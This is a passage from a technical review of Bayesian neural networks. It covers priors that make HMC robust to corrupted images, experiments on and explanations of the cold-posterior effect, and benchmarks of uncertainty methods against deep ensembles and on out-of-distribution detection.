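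For a convolutional network classifying digits, the EmpCov prior raised HMC's accuracy from 33% to 58% under Gaussian noise and from 91% to 97% under impulse noise. On CIFAR-10 it improved most results and made HMC competitive with a deep ensemble, particularly on photographs from a different collection. But HMC still did worse than the MAP estimate on photographs with altered contrast, and the prior didn't help much on digits with fog or increased brightness.

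Fog and brightness need a different fix because they raise the average pixel value. If every pixel in a patch goes up by $c$, a filter's output changes by $c$ times the sum of its weights, which can push a ReLU unit to zero across the whole image. The second prior, SumFilter, therefore penalizes that sum. With this prior, HMC matched or beat the MAP estimate on all but two of the digit corruptions in a standard benchmark, although the prior did not help with Gaussian noise.

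Each prior helps with the kind of damage it was designed for, so an engineer would have to anticipate that damage. EmpCov can also make a network less accurate. When the researchers added ten pixels that revealed the label to the training digits, then removed them at test time, EmpCov lowered a fully connected network's accuracy from 91% to 87%. The added pixels varied a lot in training, so the prior allowed them large weights.

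### Lost accuracy and missing warnings

If a classifier's accuracy on damaged images falls to 44% but its confidence falls to 44% as well, the operator could still know when to distrust it.

The evidence on whether HMC becomes less confident as its accuracy falls is incomplete. For the 20-layer network, HMC's calibration error on corrupted images was sometimes lower and sometimes higher than the other methods', and its average log-likelihood at the highest intensity was slightly below the MAP estimate's. Since HMC made more mistakes, a nearly equal log-likelihood suggests that it was less confident when wrong. For a smaller convolutional network on CIFAR-10, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues found that HMC on average beat the MAP estimate on both measures, but did much worse than a deep ensemble under heavy corruption. With impulse noise and pixelation at full strength, it did worse than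 the MAP estimate on both measures. So confidence usually fell along with accuracy, but it fell too little under some of the most harmful corruptions.

Both measures concern the averaged prediction. Neither paper reports how much the sampled networks disagreed with one another on corrupted images, although this disagreement is supposed to signal ignorance. In theory, the 100 lit pixels would leave a linear model's average prediction unchanged and add 1 to its epistemic variance, so the operator would get both an accurate prediction and a clear warning. In a network with ReLUs, the random inputs can push the samples towards different classes, which increases disagreement. But the later layers may turn most strange patterns into the same class, in which case the samples would agree on a wrong answer.

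It would also be odd to count a rise in disagreement as a success. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues argue that a model with good uncertainty should not be very uncertain about an image that is still plainly recognisable. The uncertainty nevertheless follows correctly from the prior. Independent Gaussian priors on the weights treat a border pixel as just as likely to matter as a central one, and the training data contain no evidence against this. If border pixels did carry information about the digit in some unknown way, a model should be uncertain when they lit up. Hardly anyone believes this about digits, so the problem is the prior.

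EmpCov changes that belief and removes the disagreement along with the noise. If $\epsilon$ is 0.0001, the 100 lit pixels in the linear example add only 0.01 to the variance. That is appropriate if the extra light has no bearing on the label, and EmpCov gave the best calibration and log-likelihood of the Bayesian variants on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. But an operator who wants to know about a faulty camera would get almost no warning from the variance, just as the periodic kernel gives none far from its data.

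### Ruling out the approximation

Unlike an ordinary benchmark, these experiments can separate faults in the model class, the approximation and the prior. The MAP estimate belongs to the same model class and handles the corrupted images much better than HMC, so the class contains a good enough function. A poor approximation is also an unlikely cause, because the proof about constant patterns applies to the exact posterior and more sampling changed little. On digits with altered brightness, a fully connected network's accuracy was 22% with 100 HMC samples and 23% with 1,200. That leaves the prior, and changing it recovered much of the lost accuracy.

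In the first study, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues found similar results on ordinary test data across a wide range of prior variances, and three differently shaped priors gave accuracies between 86.3% and 86.9% on the film reviews. They took this as a sign that the architecture matters more than the prior on the weights. These results can be consistent with the later finding that the prior matters, because ordinary test images vary in the same directions as the training images and so don't show the prior's effect in other directions.

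The conclusions are most secure for networks like those sampled, which were small by current standards and trained without data augmentation. Augmentation could matter because randomly altering the training images would break some of the patterns that were constant across them. The experiments also don't show whether disagreement among the samples tracks regret under distribution shift, although the stored samples would be enough to check this.

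### Sampling at the cost of training

Until recently, only those with hundreds of specialised chips could produce this kind of evidence. Sommer and Rügamer estimate that recent samplers need about as much compute as training, and they support their case with results on much larger image networks. In the table, Imagenette is a small ten-class subset of ImageNet, and weight averaging means using the average of the weights from the last part of a training run.

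| Network | Weights | Dataset | Compared with | Log-likelihood, comparison | Log-likelihood, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer residual network | 11.2 million | CIFAR-10 | Deep ensemble | −0.30 | −0.26 |
| Vision transformer | 22 million | Imagenette | Deep ensemble | −0.99 | −0.77 |
| Wide convolutional network | 73 million | CIFAR-10 | Weight averaging | −0.56 | −0.31 |

In the first two rows, accuracy rose only from 90% to 91% for the residual network and stayed at 77% for the transformer, so the gain was in the predicted probabilities. In the third row, sampling also cut the calibration error from 0.014 to 0.005.

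The first two results come from Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* In their sampler, the puck moves at a constant speed and the gradient changes only its direction. The noise in small-batch gradients replaces the random kicks. They prove that this noise distorts the result unless it is equally strong in every direction, so the sampler rescales each weight by the gradient noise recently measured for that weight. The sampler also undoes any step with an unusually large energy error. Without this safeguard, it failed badly on large networks. The new method did not clearly beat a cyclical version of SGLD from 2020, which matched its accuracy and log-likelihood on CIFAR-10 to two decimal places.

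The third row uses the sampler from *Sampling from Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors with Symmetric Minibatch Splitting Langevin Dynamics* (Paulin, Whalley and colleagues, 2024). It goes through the small batches in one order and then in reverse, which cancels much of the error. In the paper's experiments on images of clothing and faces and on chest X-rays, sampling took 40 passes over the data after 20 passes of training, while each HMC chain on CIFAR-10 took about 20 million passes.

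Much of this saving comes from sampling a different distribution. Paulin and colleagues multiply the posterior by a narrow Gaussian around the trained weights, with a variance of 1/50 per weight, which keeps the sampler in a region where the loss is well behaved. They acknowledge that this distribution may be far from the full posterior. For a weight on a pixel that is black in every training image, the exact posterior variance equals the prior variance, which is 1/5 in the HMC study, but the localised variance is only $1/(5+50)\approx0.018$. Like EmpCov, the restriction would protect accuracy when the pixel is not black at test time, but it would also remove most of the disagreement between samples.

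Sommer and Rügamer concede that nobody can guarantee convergence at this scale, and they defend sampling as a better approximation rather than an exact one. They also say that prediction is now the bottleneck, and propose compressing the samples into a smaller set after the run. Choosing that set for its performance on familiar data could easily remove the rare networks that disagree on other data.

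All three rows of the table concern ordinary test images, and good results there reveal little about how well a sampler approximates the posterior. Sommer and colleagues warn that a high log-likelihood does not imply a faithful approximation. In the 2021 study, for example, SGLD came within 0.3 points of HMC's accuracy on ordinary images but differed by eight points on corrupted ones. A harder test would be to run a new sampler on the same network and prior, and compare its predictions with those of the HMC samples on the corrupted images. The best small-batch sampler in that study predicted the same class as HMC for 81% of these images, while the HMC chains agreed with one another on 86%. Reaching 86% would be good evidence that a sampler represents the posterior, but the sampler would probably be no better than HMC at recognising the images.

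## The cold-posterior experiments and their explanations

A year before the HMC study found that Bayesian networks predict well on ordinary images, another group reported that theirs did worse than a single ordinary network until they artificially sharpened the posterior. Many engineers already did this, often without drawing attention to it. If sharpening is necessary, something must be wrong with the prior, the likelihood or the approximation, and researchers have since blamed each of these.

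### Temperature

To sharpen a posterior, one raises it to the power $1/T$, where $T$ is called the temperature:

$$p_T(w\mid D)\;\propto\;\big[p(D\mid w)\,p(w)\big]^{1/T}.$$

The standard posterior has temperature $T=1$, a cold posterior has $T$ below 1, and a warm one has $T$ above 1. As $T$ approaches zero, all the probability concentrates on the MAP estimate. A temperature of 0.01 has the same effect as counting every training example 100 times and raising the prior to the hundredth power.

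Cooling the posterior to improve predictions also reduces the disagreement that is supposed to indicate epistemic uncertainty. If the posterior is Gaussian, cooling leaves the mean unchanged and multiplies the covariance by $T$, so a temperature of 0.01 cuts the standard deviation tenfold and the epistemic variance a hundredfold. If a two-class network gives an unfamiliar input a mean score of 4 with a variance of 100, its confidence is 0.65 by the sigmoid formula used with the Laplace approximation. After cooling to 0.01, the variance is 1 and the confidence is 0.97.

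A second version cools only the likelihood. Engineers do this in variational inference when they multiply the KL term in the ELBO by a factor below 1. If the prior is Gaussian with variance $s^2$, raising it to the power $1/T$ changes its variance to $Ts^2$, so cooling the whole posterior with $T < 1$ is the same as cooling the likelihood and narrowing the prior.

The two versions differ most where the data provide no information. In the earlier regression example, all the training inputs lie on the line $x_1=x_2$, and the exact epistemic variances are as follows.

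| Posterior | Along the data | Across the data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, $T=1$ | 0.048 | 1 |
| Whole posterior cooled to 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.01 |
| Only the likelihood cooled to 0.01 | 0.0005 | 1 |

Both versions make the model almost certain about familiar inputs, but only the first removes most of the uncertainty about the novel one.

### The original experiments

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, sampled the weights of two networks at many temperatures, applying the temperature to the whole posterior. One was a 20-layer residual network for CIFAR-10, trained on randomly flipped and shifted images, and the other classified film reviews. Every weight had a standard Gaussian prior. Their small-batch sampler ran in cycles that began with large steps and ended with very small ones, and it saved one network at the end of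 each cycle. For CIFAR-10, it made 1,500 passes over the data and saved 27 networks.

An ordinary CIFAR-10 network reached 92.2% accuracy. The averaged samples did worse than this at $T=1$ but better at temperatures below about 0.1, even at 0.0001. For the film reviews, accuracy was about 81% at $T=1$, and the best temperatures were between 0.01 and 0.2. Cooling also improved calibration on both tasks. Wenzel and colleagues then searched earlier work and found no Bayesian deep learning paper that reported good performance at $T=1$. In two of the papers that used cold posteriors, the cooling had started as a coding accident.

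They made several checks on the sampler:

- In a correct simulation, the momenta follow a known Gaussian distribution, and theirs did.
- On small networks with data generated from the prior, where $T=1$ must be best on average, the sampler agreed with HMC and both did best at $T=1$.
- Batch sizes from 32 to 256 all gave the best CIFAR-10 results below $T=1$, so noise from small batches could not be the whole cause.
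- Extrapolating to infinitely many samples gave a CIFAR-10 loss of 0.341 at $T=1$, which was still worse than the loss of the cold posteriors.

These checks rule out crude errors, but the momenta can be correct even if the weights have explored only a small region. The comparison with HMC used networks with only ten units per layer. The text result was also fragile. When Izmailov and colleagues ran the original code with its default settings, they got 85.5% accuracy at $T=1$. They also ran HMC on the film reviews at six temperatures from 0.03 to 10, and $T=1$ gave the highest accuracy and log-likelihood.

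### Data augmentation

Izmailov and colleagues reproduced the effect on CIFAR-10 and traced it to data augmentation. They ran the original sampler with and without augmented images. They also tried replacing batch normalisation with a method that normalises each image separately.

| Normalisation | Altered images | Accuracy, $T=1$ | Accuracy, $T=0.1$ | Loss, $T=1$ | Loss, $T=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
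| Batch | Yes | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| Separate | Yes | 85.5% | 89.6% | 0.434 | 0.317 |
| Batch | No | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| Separate | No | 84.3% | 80.8% | 0.471 | 0.574 |

Cooling the posterior raised accuracy by about four points with data augmentation and lowered it by two to three points without it. The best result in the table used both, so an engineer who wants the most accurate network has reason to do the same.

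Augmentation has this effect because of how samplers handle the altered copies. Each time an image comes up, the sampler uses a random copy, so over many steps it works with the average log probability. For $K$ copies $x_1,\dots,x_K$ of one image, this is

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p(y\mid x_k,w)=\log\prod_{k=1}^{K}p(y\mid x_k,w)^{1/K}.$$

With data augmentation, each of the $K$ copies of a labelled example counts as only $1/K$ of an example. Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022) argue in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* that this softens the likelihood and leads to underfitting, which cooling corrects. *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion and shows that cooling the likelihood alone is enough.

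The average is also not a valid likelihood, because its probabilities may not add up to one. Suppose a network gives the first of two classes a probability of 0.9 on one copy and 0.5 on another. The formula gives $\sqrt{0.9\times0.5}\approx0.67$ for the first class and $\sqrt{0.1\times0.5}\approx0.22$ for the second, which add up to only 0.89.

Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021), in *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*, tested whether this flaw causes the effect. They built valid likelihoods by averaging either the network's probabilities or its scores over the copies before taking the logarithm. They computed the likelihood exactly when each image had a fixed set of eight copies, and used a lower bound based on eight random copies when the number of possible copies was practically unlimited. Cooling still helped a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10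 in every case except when they averaged the scores over a fixed set. They give that exception little weight because the model performed by far the worst.

They also reject the argument that augmentation justifies cooling because it adds data. A person labels only the original image, so the labels of the copies are not independent. If each copy counted as a full example, rotating one image by every possible angle would produce infinitely many examples, and the prior would no longer matter. In their view, a model with augmentation is closer to the truth because it predicts better, so the absence of the cold-posterior effect without augmentation may be the artefact.

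Their experiment shows that an invalid likelihood formula is not the cause, but it does not rule out that the likelihood is too soft, because their valid likelihoods still treat one label per image as weak evidence. Augmentation isn't necessary for the effect. Without it, Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, found no effect on the full CIFAR-10 or house-number datasets, but they did find it when they trained on random subsets of the house numbers.

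### Labels on which everyone agreed

In *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, Aitchison (2020) derives a cold likelihood from how people assemble image datasets. The creators of CIFAR-10 told their labellers that wrongly including an image was worse than wrongly leaving one out. In Aitchison's simplified model, $S$ people label each image independently, and the image enters the dataset only if they all agree.

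1. The probability that one person chooses class $y$ is $p(y\mid x,w)$, the network's output.
2. The probability that all $S$ people choose $y$ is $p(y\mid x,w)^S$.
3. An image with label $y$ in the dataset therefore contributes $p(y\mid x,w)^S$ to the likelihood, which is the ordinary likelihood cooled to $T=1/S$.

If the network gives an image a probability of 0.9 of being a cat and 0.1 of being a dog, three people labeling it independently will all say "cat" with probability 0.729 and all say "dog" with probability 0.001. The remaining 27% of the time, they disagree and discard the image. An image's survival therefore suggests that it is not close to the boundary between cats and dogs. Standard cold posteriors leave out the full likelihood's term for the discarded images, which nobody can compute without knowing what those images were.

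Aitchison tested the theory on photographs of galaxies that about 50 volunteers had classified. As the temperature fell, the test error and log-likelihood changed by a factor of about three on the images with the most agreement, but by only about 20% on randomly chosen images. On CIFAR-10, adding random errors to the labels removed the benefit of cooling and eventually reversed it. In another test, training on about 50 human labels per image instead of one almost eliminated the effect. This result is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Aitchison points out, using 50 labels makes the likelihood about 50 times stronger, which is very similar to cooling.

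People had curated both datasets, yet neither showed an effect when used in full without augmentation, which counts against this explanation. Noci and colleagues also simulated curation, sampling labels from a trained network instead of collecting them from people. They found no cold-posterior effect when they curated only the training images, but it appeared when they curated the test images too. Similarly, in Aitchison's simulations, the best temperature stayed near 1 when the test accounted for the discarded inputs. Cooling may therefore improve benchmark scores partly because benchmarks leave out ambiguous images, which a deployed classifier will still receive.

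### Overstated label noise

A more general form of this argument is that the model assumes more random label errors than there are. Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, demonstrated this by fitting exact Gaussian-process regression, with the correct kernel, to 100 points generated with a noise standard deviation of 0.1. The best temperature was $T=1$ when the model assumed the correct noise, below 1 when it assumed a standard deviation of 1, and above 1 when it assumed 0.01. Neither a faulty sampler nor augmentation can explain these results.

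Cooling the whole posterior is equivalent to multiplying both the noise variance and the prior variance of the function by $T$. If the model assumes a noise standard deviation of 1 when the true value is 0.1, a temperature of 0.01 corrects it. But it also reduces the prior variance from its correct value of 1 to 0.01, so far from the data the model's standard deviation is then 0.1 instead of 1. Cooling only the likelihood would give the correct posterior over functions.

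Classification models have no separate setting for label noise. Kapoor and colleagues illustrate the consequence with 100 classes and a prior that treats all sets of class probabilities as equally likely. After one label, the expected probability of the observed class is only $2/101$, or about 2%. If we cool the likelihood, the label counts as $1/T$ observations and the expected probability becomes

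$$\frac{1+1/T}{C+1/T},$$

where $C$ is the number of classes. This is about 0.5 at $T=0.01$ and 0.91 at $T=0.001$. Real networks have a different prior over class probabilities, so the figures are only illustrative. For an infinitely wide network with one choice of prior scale, Adlam and colleagues calculated a 2% chance that a second label for the same image would differ from the first. Cooling to 0.01 reduced this to about 0.4%. The same kind of network also did better on CIFAR-10 at temperatures below 1, although its likelihood had just one term for each of the 45,000 training images.

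Kapoor and colleagues replaced the usual likelihood with one that has a parameter for label noise and is based on the Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets of class probabilities. At $T=1$, the new likelihood matched or exceeded the performance of cold posteriors, even with augmentation. This is good evidence that a poor likelihood can account for the cold-posterior effect, but the engineer still has to set the noise parameter, which has much the same effect as the temperature.

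### Poor priors

Wenzel and colleagues suspected that the prior caused the cold-posterior effect. The effect got stronger as they made their networks deeper or wider, and changing the variance of the Gaussian prior did not remove it. Since the likelihood has one factor per example and the prior has only one, a bad prior should do the most damage when data are scarce. Consistent with this, Noci and colleagues found that the effect grew as they reduced the number of house-number training images from about 33,000 to 4,000.

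The same pattern appeared in a small problem with two clusters of points for which a straight line is the best possible boundary. With 32 points, the standard posterior of a network with one hidden layer gave a more complicated boundary than the posterior at $T=0.01$. This suggests that a Gaussian prior can give too much weight to complicated functions. But a small sample also has fewer labels to counteract a likelihood that is too soft, so these experiments can't fully separate the two causes.

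Vincent Fortuin and co-authors tried other priors in 2021, including heavy-tailed ones such as the Student-t and Laplace distributions, which give large weights more probability than a Gaussian does. According to Noci and colleagues' summary, heavy-tailed priors improved fully connected networks and reduced their need for cooling. They also removed the cold-posterior effect in convolutional networks, but improved performance less. A prior that correlated neighbouring weights in a filter improved convolutional networks but did not reduce the effect. Nabarro and colleagues say that this prior increased the effect in a residual network on CIFAR-10.

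Kapoor and colleagues are not convinced that poor priors explain the cold-posterior effect. They note that in a fully connected network without augmentation, cooling had improved accuracy on clothing images by only about 0.25 percentage points, and that neither heavy-tailed nor correlated priors removed the effect in convolutional networks with augmentation. A better prior can thus improve predictions without removing the benefit of cooling, as one would expect if the likelihood were also wrong.

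### Underfitting and confident priors

Either a cold or a warm posterior can help when a model is misspecified. In Grünwald and van Ommen's linear models, the posterior overfitted, and a warm likelihood corrected this. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024), a doctoral thesis, argues that misspecification leads to a cold-posterior effect only if the posterior underfits. A bad prior, data augmentation and overstated label noise can all cause underfitting.

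The thesis also shows that a cold posterior is itself a proper Bayesian posterior for a model with a different prior and likelihood. We can see how by splitting the cold likelihood of one example into two factors:

$$p(y\mid x,w)^{1/T}=\frac{p(y\mid x,w)^{1/T}}{\sum_k p(k\mid x,w)^{1/T}}\;\times\;\sum_k p(k\mid x,w)^{1/T}.$$

The first factor is a valid likelihood, equal to the softmax after dividing the scores by $T$. The second does not depend on the label, so it can serve as part of a prior that favours networks that are confident about the training inputs. With two classes and $T=1/3$, this second factor is 0.73 for a network that outputs 0.9 and 0.1, but only 0.25 for one that outputs 0.5 for both. The value 0.73 is also the probability that Aitchison's three labellers agree, so a curated dataset leads to the same formula as a prior belief in confident classifiers.

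This makes cooling easier to defend, but it doesn't justify any particular temperature. The second factor also contains only the training inputs, so it doesn't encode any belief about how confident a network should be on an unfamiliar image.

### Errors in the approximation

The explanations so far concern the exact posterior, but approximations can add a separate effect. Odgers and colleagues showed that mean-field inference tends to overstate the variance of predictions on familiar inputs, and cooling can correct this. In the regression example, a temperature of 0.52 lowers the mean-field variance along the data from 1/11 to the correct 1/21. But it also lowers the variance across the data from 1/11 of its correct value to 1/21 of it.

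Small-batch samplers have a similar problem, because noise in their gradients raises their effective temperature. Aitchison suggests that cooling may partly compensate for this. However, Aitchison also found a strong effect in MAP estimation, which involves no sampling and has no spread to correct, so approximation error cannot be the only cause. The effect came from cooling only the likelihood, since cooling the whole posterior cannot move its peak. This amounts to using less weight decay, and it greatly improved an 18-layer network without batch normalisation.

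### Seven methods and four priors

Cheng and colleagues compared the influence of the prior with that of the approximation. They tested seven methods:

- two forms of mean-field variational inference, Bayes by Backprop and IVON;
- the linearised Laplace approximation with a diagonal covariance;
- repulsive ensembles, with the repulsion acting either on the weights or on the outputs;
- Stein variational gradient descent, a related method that averages gradients across the networks as well as pushing them apart, again in both versions.

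They combined these methods with Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t priors, except where the Laplace approximation software did not support a prior. They tested them on handwritten digits, clothing images and CIFAR-10, without data augmentation, and cooled the whole posterior from $T=1$ to $T=10^{-7}$. For each combination of method, prior, dataset and temperature, they tuned the training settings and then ran three random starts.

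The prior family mattered less than the method and the temperature. For a given method and dataset, the accuracy curves mostly overlapped across priors, even though the priors have very different tails. Both mean-field methods needed cooling and still had the lowest accuracy at their best temperatures. The Laplace approximation was also sensitive to temperature, though less consistently, and had good log-likelihoods but poor calibration. Temperature hardly affected the results of ensembles that applied repulsion to the weights, and slightly affected those of ensembles that applied it to the outputs. These ensembles often matched or beat ordinary training.

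Since all the methods used the same images and likelihood, and the choice of prior mattered little, the differences between them must come largely from the approximations. This fits the mean-field theorem. The ensembles may have been stable for a simpler reason, which is that their repulsion was too weak to matter. Cooling multiplies the pull towards high posterior probability by $1/T$, which weakens the repulsion by comparison. If the repulsion was already negligible, the method was close to an ordinary deep ensemble at every temperature, and its stability would not show that it represents the posterior well.

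The result about priors is limited because Cheng and colleagues fixed the width of each prior and did not test priors designed for a particular architecture or priors over functions. In Fortuin's earlier experiments, the prior also made little difference with mean-field inference but a clear difference with sampling, so a poor approximation of the posterior may hide the prior's effect.

They also chose the training settings by validation accuracy, which may favour settings that classify well but estimate uncertainty poorly. They had a limited tuning budget and did not test on unfamiliar or corrupted images. Their advice to choose the method first, then the temperature, then the prior is therefore sensible for prediction on familiar images. The prior may matter far more on other images, as it did in the HMC experiments.

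### Which explanations can be true together

In 2023, Arbel and colleagues still considered the cold-posterior effect not completely explained. But most of the explanations are compatible, because each describes a different way a model can fit its training labels too loosely or be too uncertain about familiar inputs. Noci and colleagues produced the effect separately with data augmentation, simulated curation and small samples, and they do not expect a single fix.

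No single cause explains all the cold-posterior results. Data augmentation accounts for most of the original CIFAR-10 result, but the effect also occurs in mean-field networks without augmentation and in exact Bayesian regression with the wrong noise level. Faulty sampling cannot explain the regression result, because the posterior there is computed exactly. In the HMC experiments, the standard posterior predicted well on ordinary data, so not all Bayesian neural networks need cooling.

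### Tuning on familiar data

Engineers usually choose a temperature by its performance on held-out examples from the same source as the training data, but these examples are a poor guide to the right temperature for unfamiliar inputs. In the regression example, the noise variance is 1 and the epistemic variance along the direction of the data is only 0.048. If the noise estimate stays the same, cooling to 0.01 hardly changes the predictions for held-out inputs, but it reduces the epistemic variance perpendicular to the data from 1 to 0.01. More data make the problem worse. *Priors Matter* (2025), a study of Bayesian reinforcement learning, cites a proof that under certain conditions temperature stops affecting predictive performance when the sample is large.

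Cooling can still make predictions on corrupted images more accurate. Izmailov and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits and tested it on images with added random noise. At a noise standard deviation of 3, an ordinary network classified almost 60% of the images correctly, while a single HMC sample classified only about 20% correctly. When the posterior was cooled to $T=0.001$, HMC was about as robust as ordinary training. They expected cooling to help on corrupted CIFAR-10 images too but did not test it.

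The earlier example of always-black pixels shows why cooling improves predictions but weakens warnings about unfamiliar inputs. Cooling the whole posterior to 0.001 makes the standard deviation of an unconstrained weight about 32 times smaller. If 100 such pixels light up, the variance they add to a linear model's prediction falls from 1 to 0.001. The random weights no longer distort the prediction, but the variance is also too small to signal that the input is unfamiliar. In a linear model, cooling multiplies every epistemic variance by the same factor, so a detector that only ranks inputs by this variance would work as well as before. A detector with a fixed threshold would not, and confidence computed from the averaged prediction would be too high.

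Some systems use the disagreement directly to choose actions. In *Priors Matter*, agents used Bayesian networks to learn simplified Atari games and needed uncertainty to decide what to explore. Colder posteriors performed better there too, over 50 random starts at each of five temperatures. Less disagreement is therefore not always harmful, even when a system relies on it. But a game score depends on both exploration and prediction, so it does not show whether the agents were uncertain in the right situations.

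Aitchison warns that if a network needs a lot of cooling, the prior or the inference may be flawed, and that fixing them is essential for accurate uncertainty. An engineer who still has to cool can cool only the likelihood, which keeps the prior's full variance in directions that the data don't constrain. This preserves the epistemic uncertainty from those directions, but also the random weights that made HMC less accurate on damaged images.

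## Benchmarks that compare the methods with ensembles and simple baselines

Few engineers have the compute to check a method against HMC, so they usually choose one by its benchmark results. The deep ensemble is the method to beat in most benchmarks.

In 2019, Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues ran a benchmark whose design later ones followed. They trained several popular methods on ordinary data and measured accuracy and calibration as they increasingly corrupted or shifted the test data. A simple baseline, which divides all of a single network's scores by a constant chosen on held-out data, was well calibrated on ordinary data but not under shift. According to the summary in *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023), deep ensembles did best overall and variational inference did worst.

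Seligmann and colleagues tested newer methods on larger networks and more realistic shifts. They used six datasets from WILDS, a collection in which the test data come from new places, cameras or users. One task was to estimate wealth from satellite images, and the other five were to classify wildlife photographs, satellite images, cells, online comments and product reviews. For the classification tasks, they fine-tuned networks already trained on a similar task. They compared deep ensembles with several approximations around a single peak, and also built ensembles of each approximation.

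In general, ensembles of approximations were clearly more accurate and better calibrated than single approximations, except when fine-tuning large language models. A likely reason for the exception is that all members of a fine-tuned ensemble start from the same pretrained weights and so learn similar functions. For fine-tuning, Bayes by Backprop on the last layer was by far the most accurate method, and SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights visited near the end of training, was the best calibrated.

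Seligmann and colleagues also compared the methods' predictions on CIFAR-10 with those from the published HMC samples. The newer single-peak approximations were closer to HMC than deep ensembles were, and ensembles of these approximations were closer still. Closeness to the posterior therefore does not easily explain why deep ensembles do well in benchmarks.

These comparisons judged the averaged prediction, but in 2024 Bálint Mucsányi and colleagues tested whether nineteen methods could separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Different methods did best at detecting unfamiliar inputs, abstaining from doubtful predictions, calibrating confidence and estimating label noise. On standard benchmarks, estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty ranked the inputs similarly, with a rank correlation of at least 0.78. Mucsányi and colleagues concluded that the two estimates measured the same thing.

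A high correlation between the estimates of epistemic uncertainty and noise could also be correct, because a network may make its largest errors on the most ambiguous images. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, which Mucsányi co-wrote two years later, checked this on regression problems whose exact posterior was known. The average rank correlation was 0.42 between the true epistemic variance and the true noise, and 0.36 between a deep ensemble's estimates of them. The ensemble's estimates were therefore no more correlated than the true values, although those of some other methods were far more correlated.

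### Disagreement that shrinks as networks grow

In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) found that larger networks disagreed less, contrary to what one might expect. They trained ensembles of ten networks with two hidden layers, and similar networks with Monte Carlo dropout, while varying the layer sizes and the amount of data. On handwritten digits, the mutual information for test images, which measures this disagreement, fell as the networks grew. On CIFAR-10, it was low for large networks trained on few images, where it should have been highest.

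This affected the detection of unfamiliar images. For the CIFAR-10 networks, the AUROC for detecting house numbers fell below 0.5 when large networks had little data and when small networks had a lot. Large networks with plenty of data, the usual case in practice, detected house numbers well.

Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024), in *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured how often an ensemble's mutual information followed the expected trends of rising with network size and falling with more training data. It rose in none of the steps to the next larger network on digits, 17% on house numbers and 15% on CIFAR-10. It fell in all of the steps to a larger training set on digits and 88% on house numbers, but in only 42% on CIFAR-10.

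They blame the approximation to the posterior, because under exact inference new data cannot raise mutual information on average. Let $y$ be the label of a test input and $y'$ a new training label. Labels are independent once the weights are known, so

$$I(y;w\mid D)-\mathbb E_{y'}\big[I(y;w\mid D,y')\big]=I(y;y'\mid D)\ge 0 .$$

The expected reduction equals the information that one label carries about the other, which is never negative, but this expectation is over labels drawn from the model's own predictions. If the prior or model class is wrong, real labels can be more surprising than labels drawn from those predictions and raise the mutual information even under exact inference. A rise in mutual information therefore makes a poor approximation likely but does not prove it.

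No comparable theorem exists for network size. In linear regression with $P$ uncorrelated features, the average epistemic variance is $P/(1/s^2+n/\sigma^2)$, which rises with $P$, but each extra feature also widens the prior over functions. If the prior is instead scaled to a network's width, the exact variance approaches that of the matching Gaussian process as the network widens. The exact posterior therefore gives no reason to expect disagreement to vanish in very wide networks.

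*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) reproduces the effect on digits and offers an explanation. If each member of a larger ensemble is the average prediction of $M$ networks, the variance between members is $1/M$ of the variance between individual networks. It therefore approaches zero as $M$ grows, even though the individual networks disagree as much as before. Kirsch suggests that a wide network does something similar internally by averaging over many units.

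To test this, Kirsch took one wide digit network and learned ten masks that each kept a different part of its weights. The ten resulting networks had nearly as much mutual information as a trained ensemble of equally wide networks. This is weak support, because the procedure chose the masks partly to make the networks differ, and Kirsch accepts that the result does not prove the explanation. In the same experiments, wider networks were slightly better at distinguishing clothing from digits, even though their mutual information was lower. As with cooling, this drop in mutual information matters most to an operator who uses a fixed threshold.

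Fellaji and colleagues propose a training method that restores the expected trends. It trains each network in a ten-network ensemble to favour a different class, as if every real example came with an extra example labelled with that class and given a weight of 0.05. With this method, mutual information rose with network size in at least 96% of steps. Averaged over all sizes, the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images rose from 0.69 to 0.74 on CIFAR-10 but fell from 0.88 to 0.86 on digits.

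The two trends are too weak a test of epistemic uncertainty, because this method makes the ensemble members disagree however much data they have. If an image certainly belongs to one class, a member that favours another class does best by giving the true class a probability of $1/1.05\approx0.95$. Even with unlimited data, the ten members would still have a mutual information of about 0.14 bits on such an image.

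### Small training sets

The case for Bayesian methods is stronger when data are scarce, because the prior then matters more and an ordinary network easily overfits. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, compared mean-field networks with single ordinary networks trained on at most 5,000 images. They started from random weights for digits and from ImageNet weights for CIFAR-10, where they also centred the prior on those weights. Each Bayesian prediction used 500 sampled networks.

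The table gives the AUROC averaged over four collections of unfamiliar images. The neighbour score uses the distance between a new image's class scores and those of the nearest training images, adjusted for how clearly the new image belongs to one class.

| Training set | Ordinary network, entropy | Ordinary network, neighbour score | Mean-field, entropy | Mean-field, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
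| 500 digits | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 digits | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 5,000 digits | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 5,000 CIFAR-10 images | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.69 |

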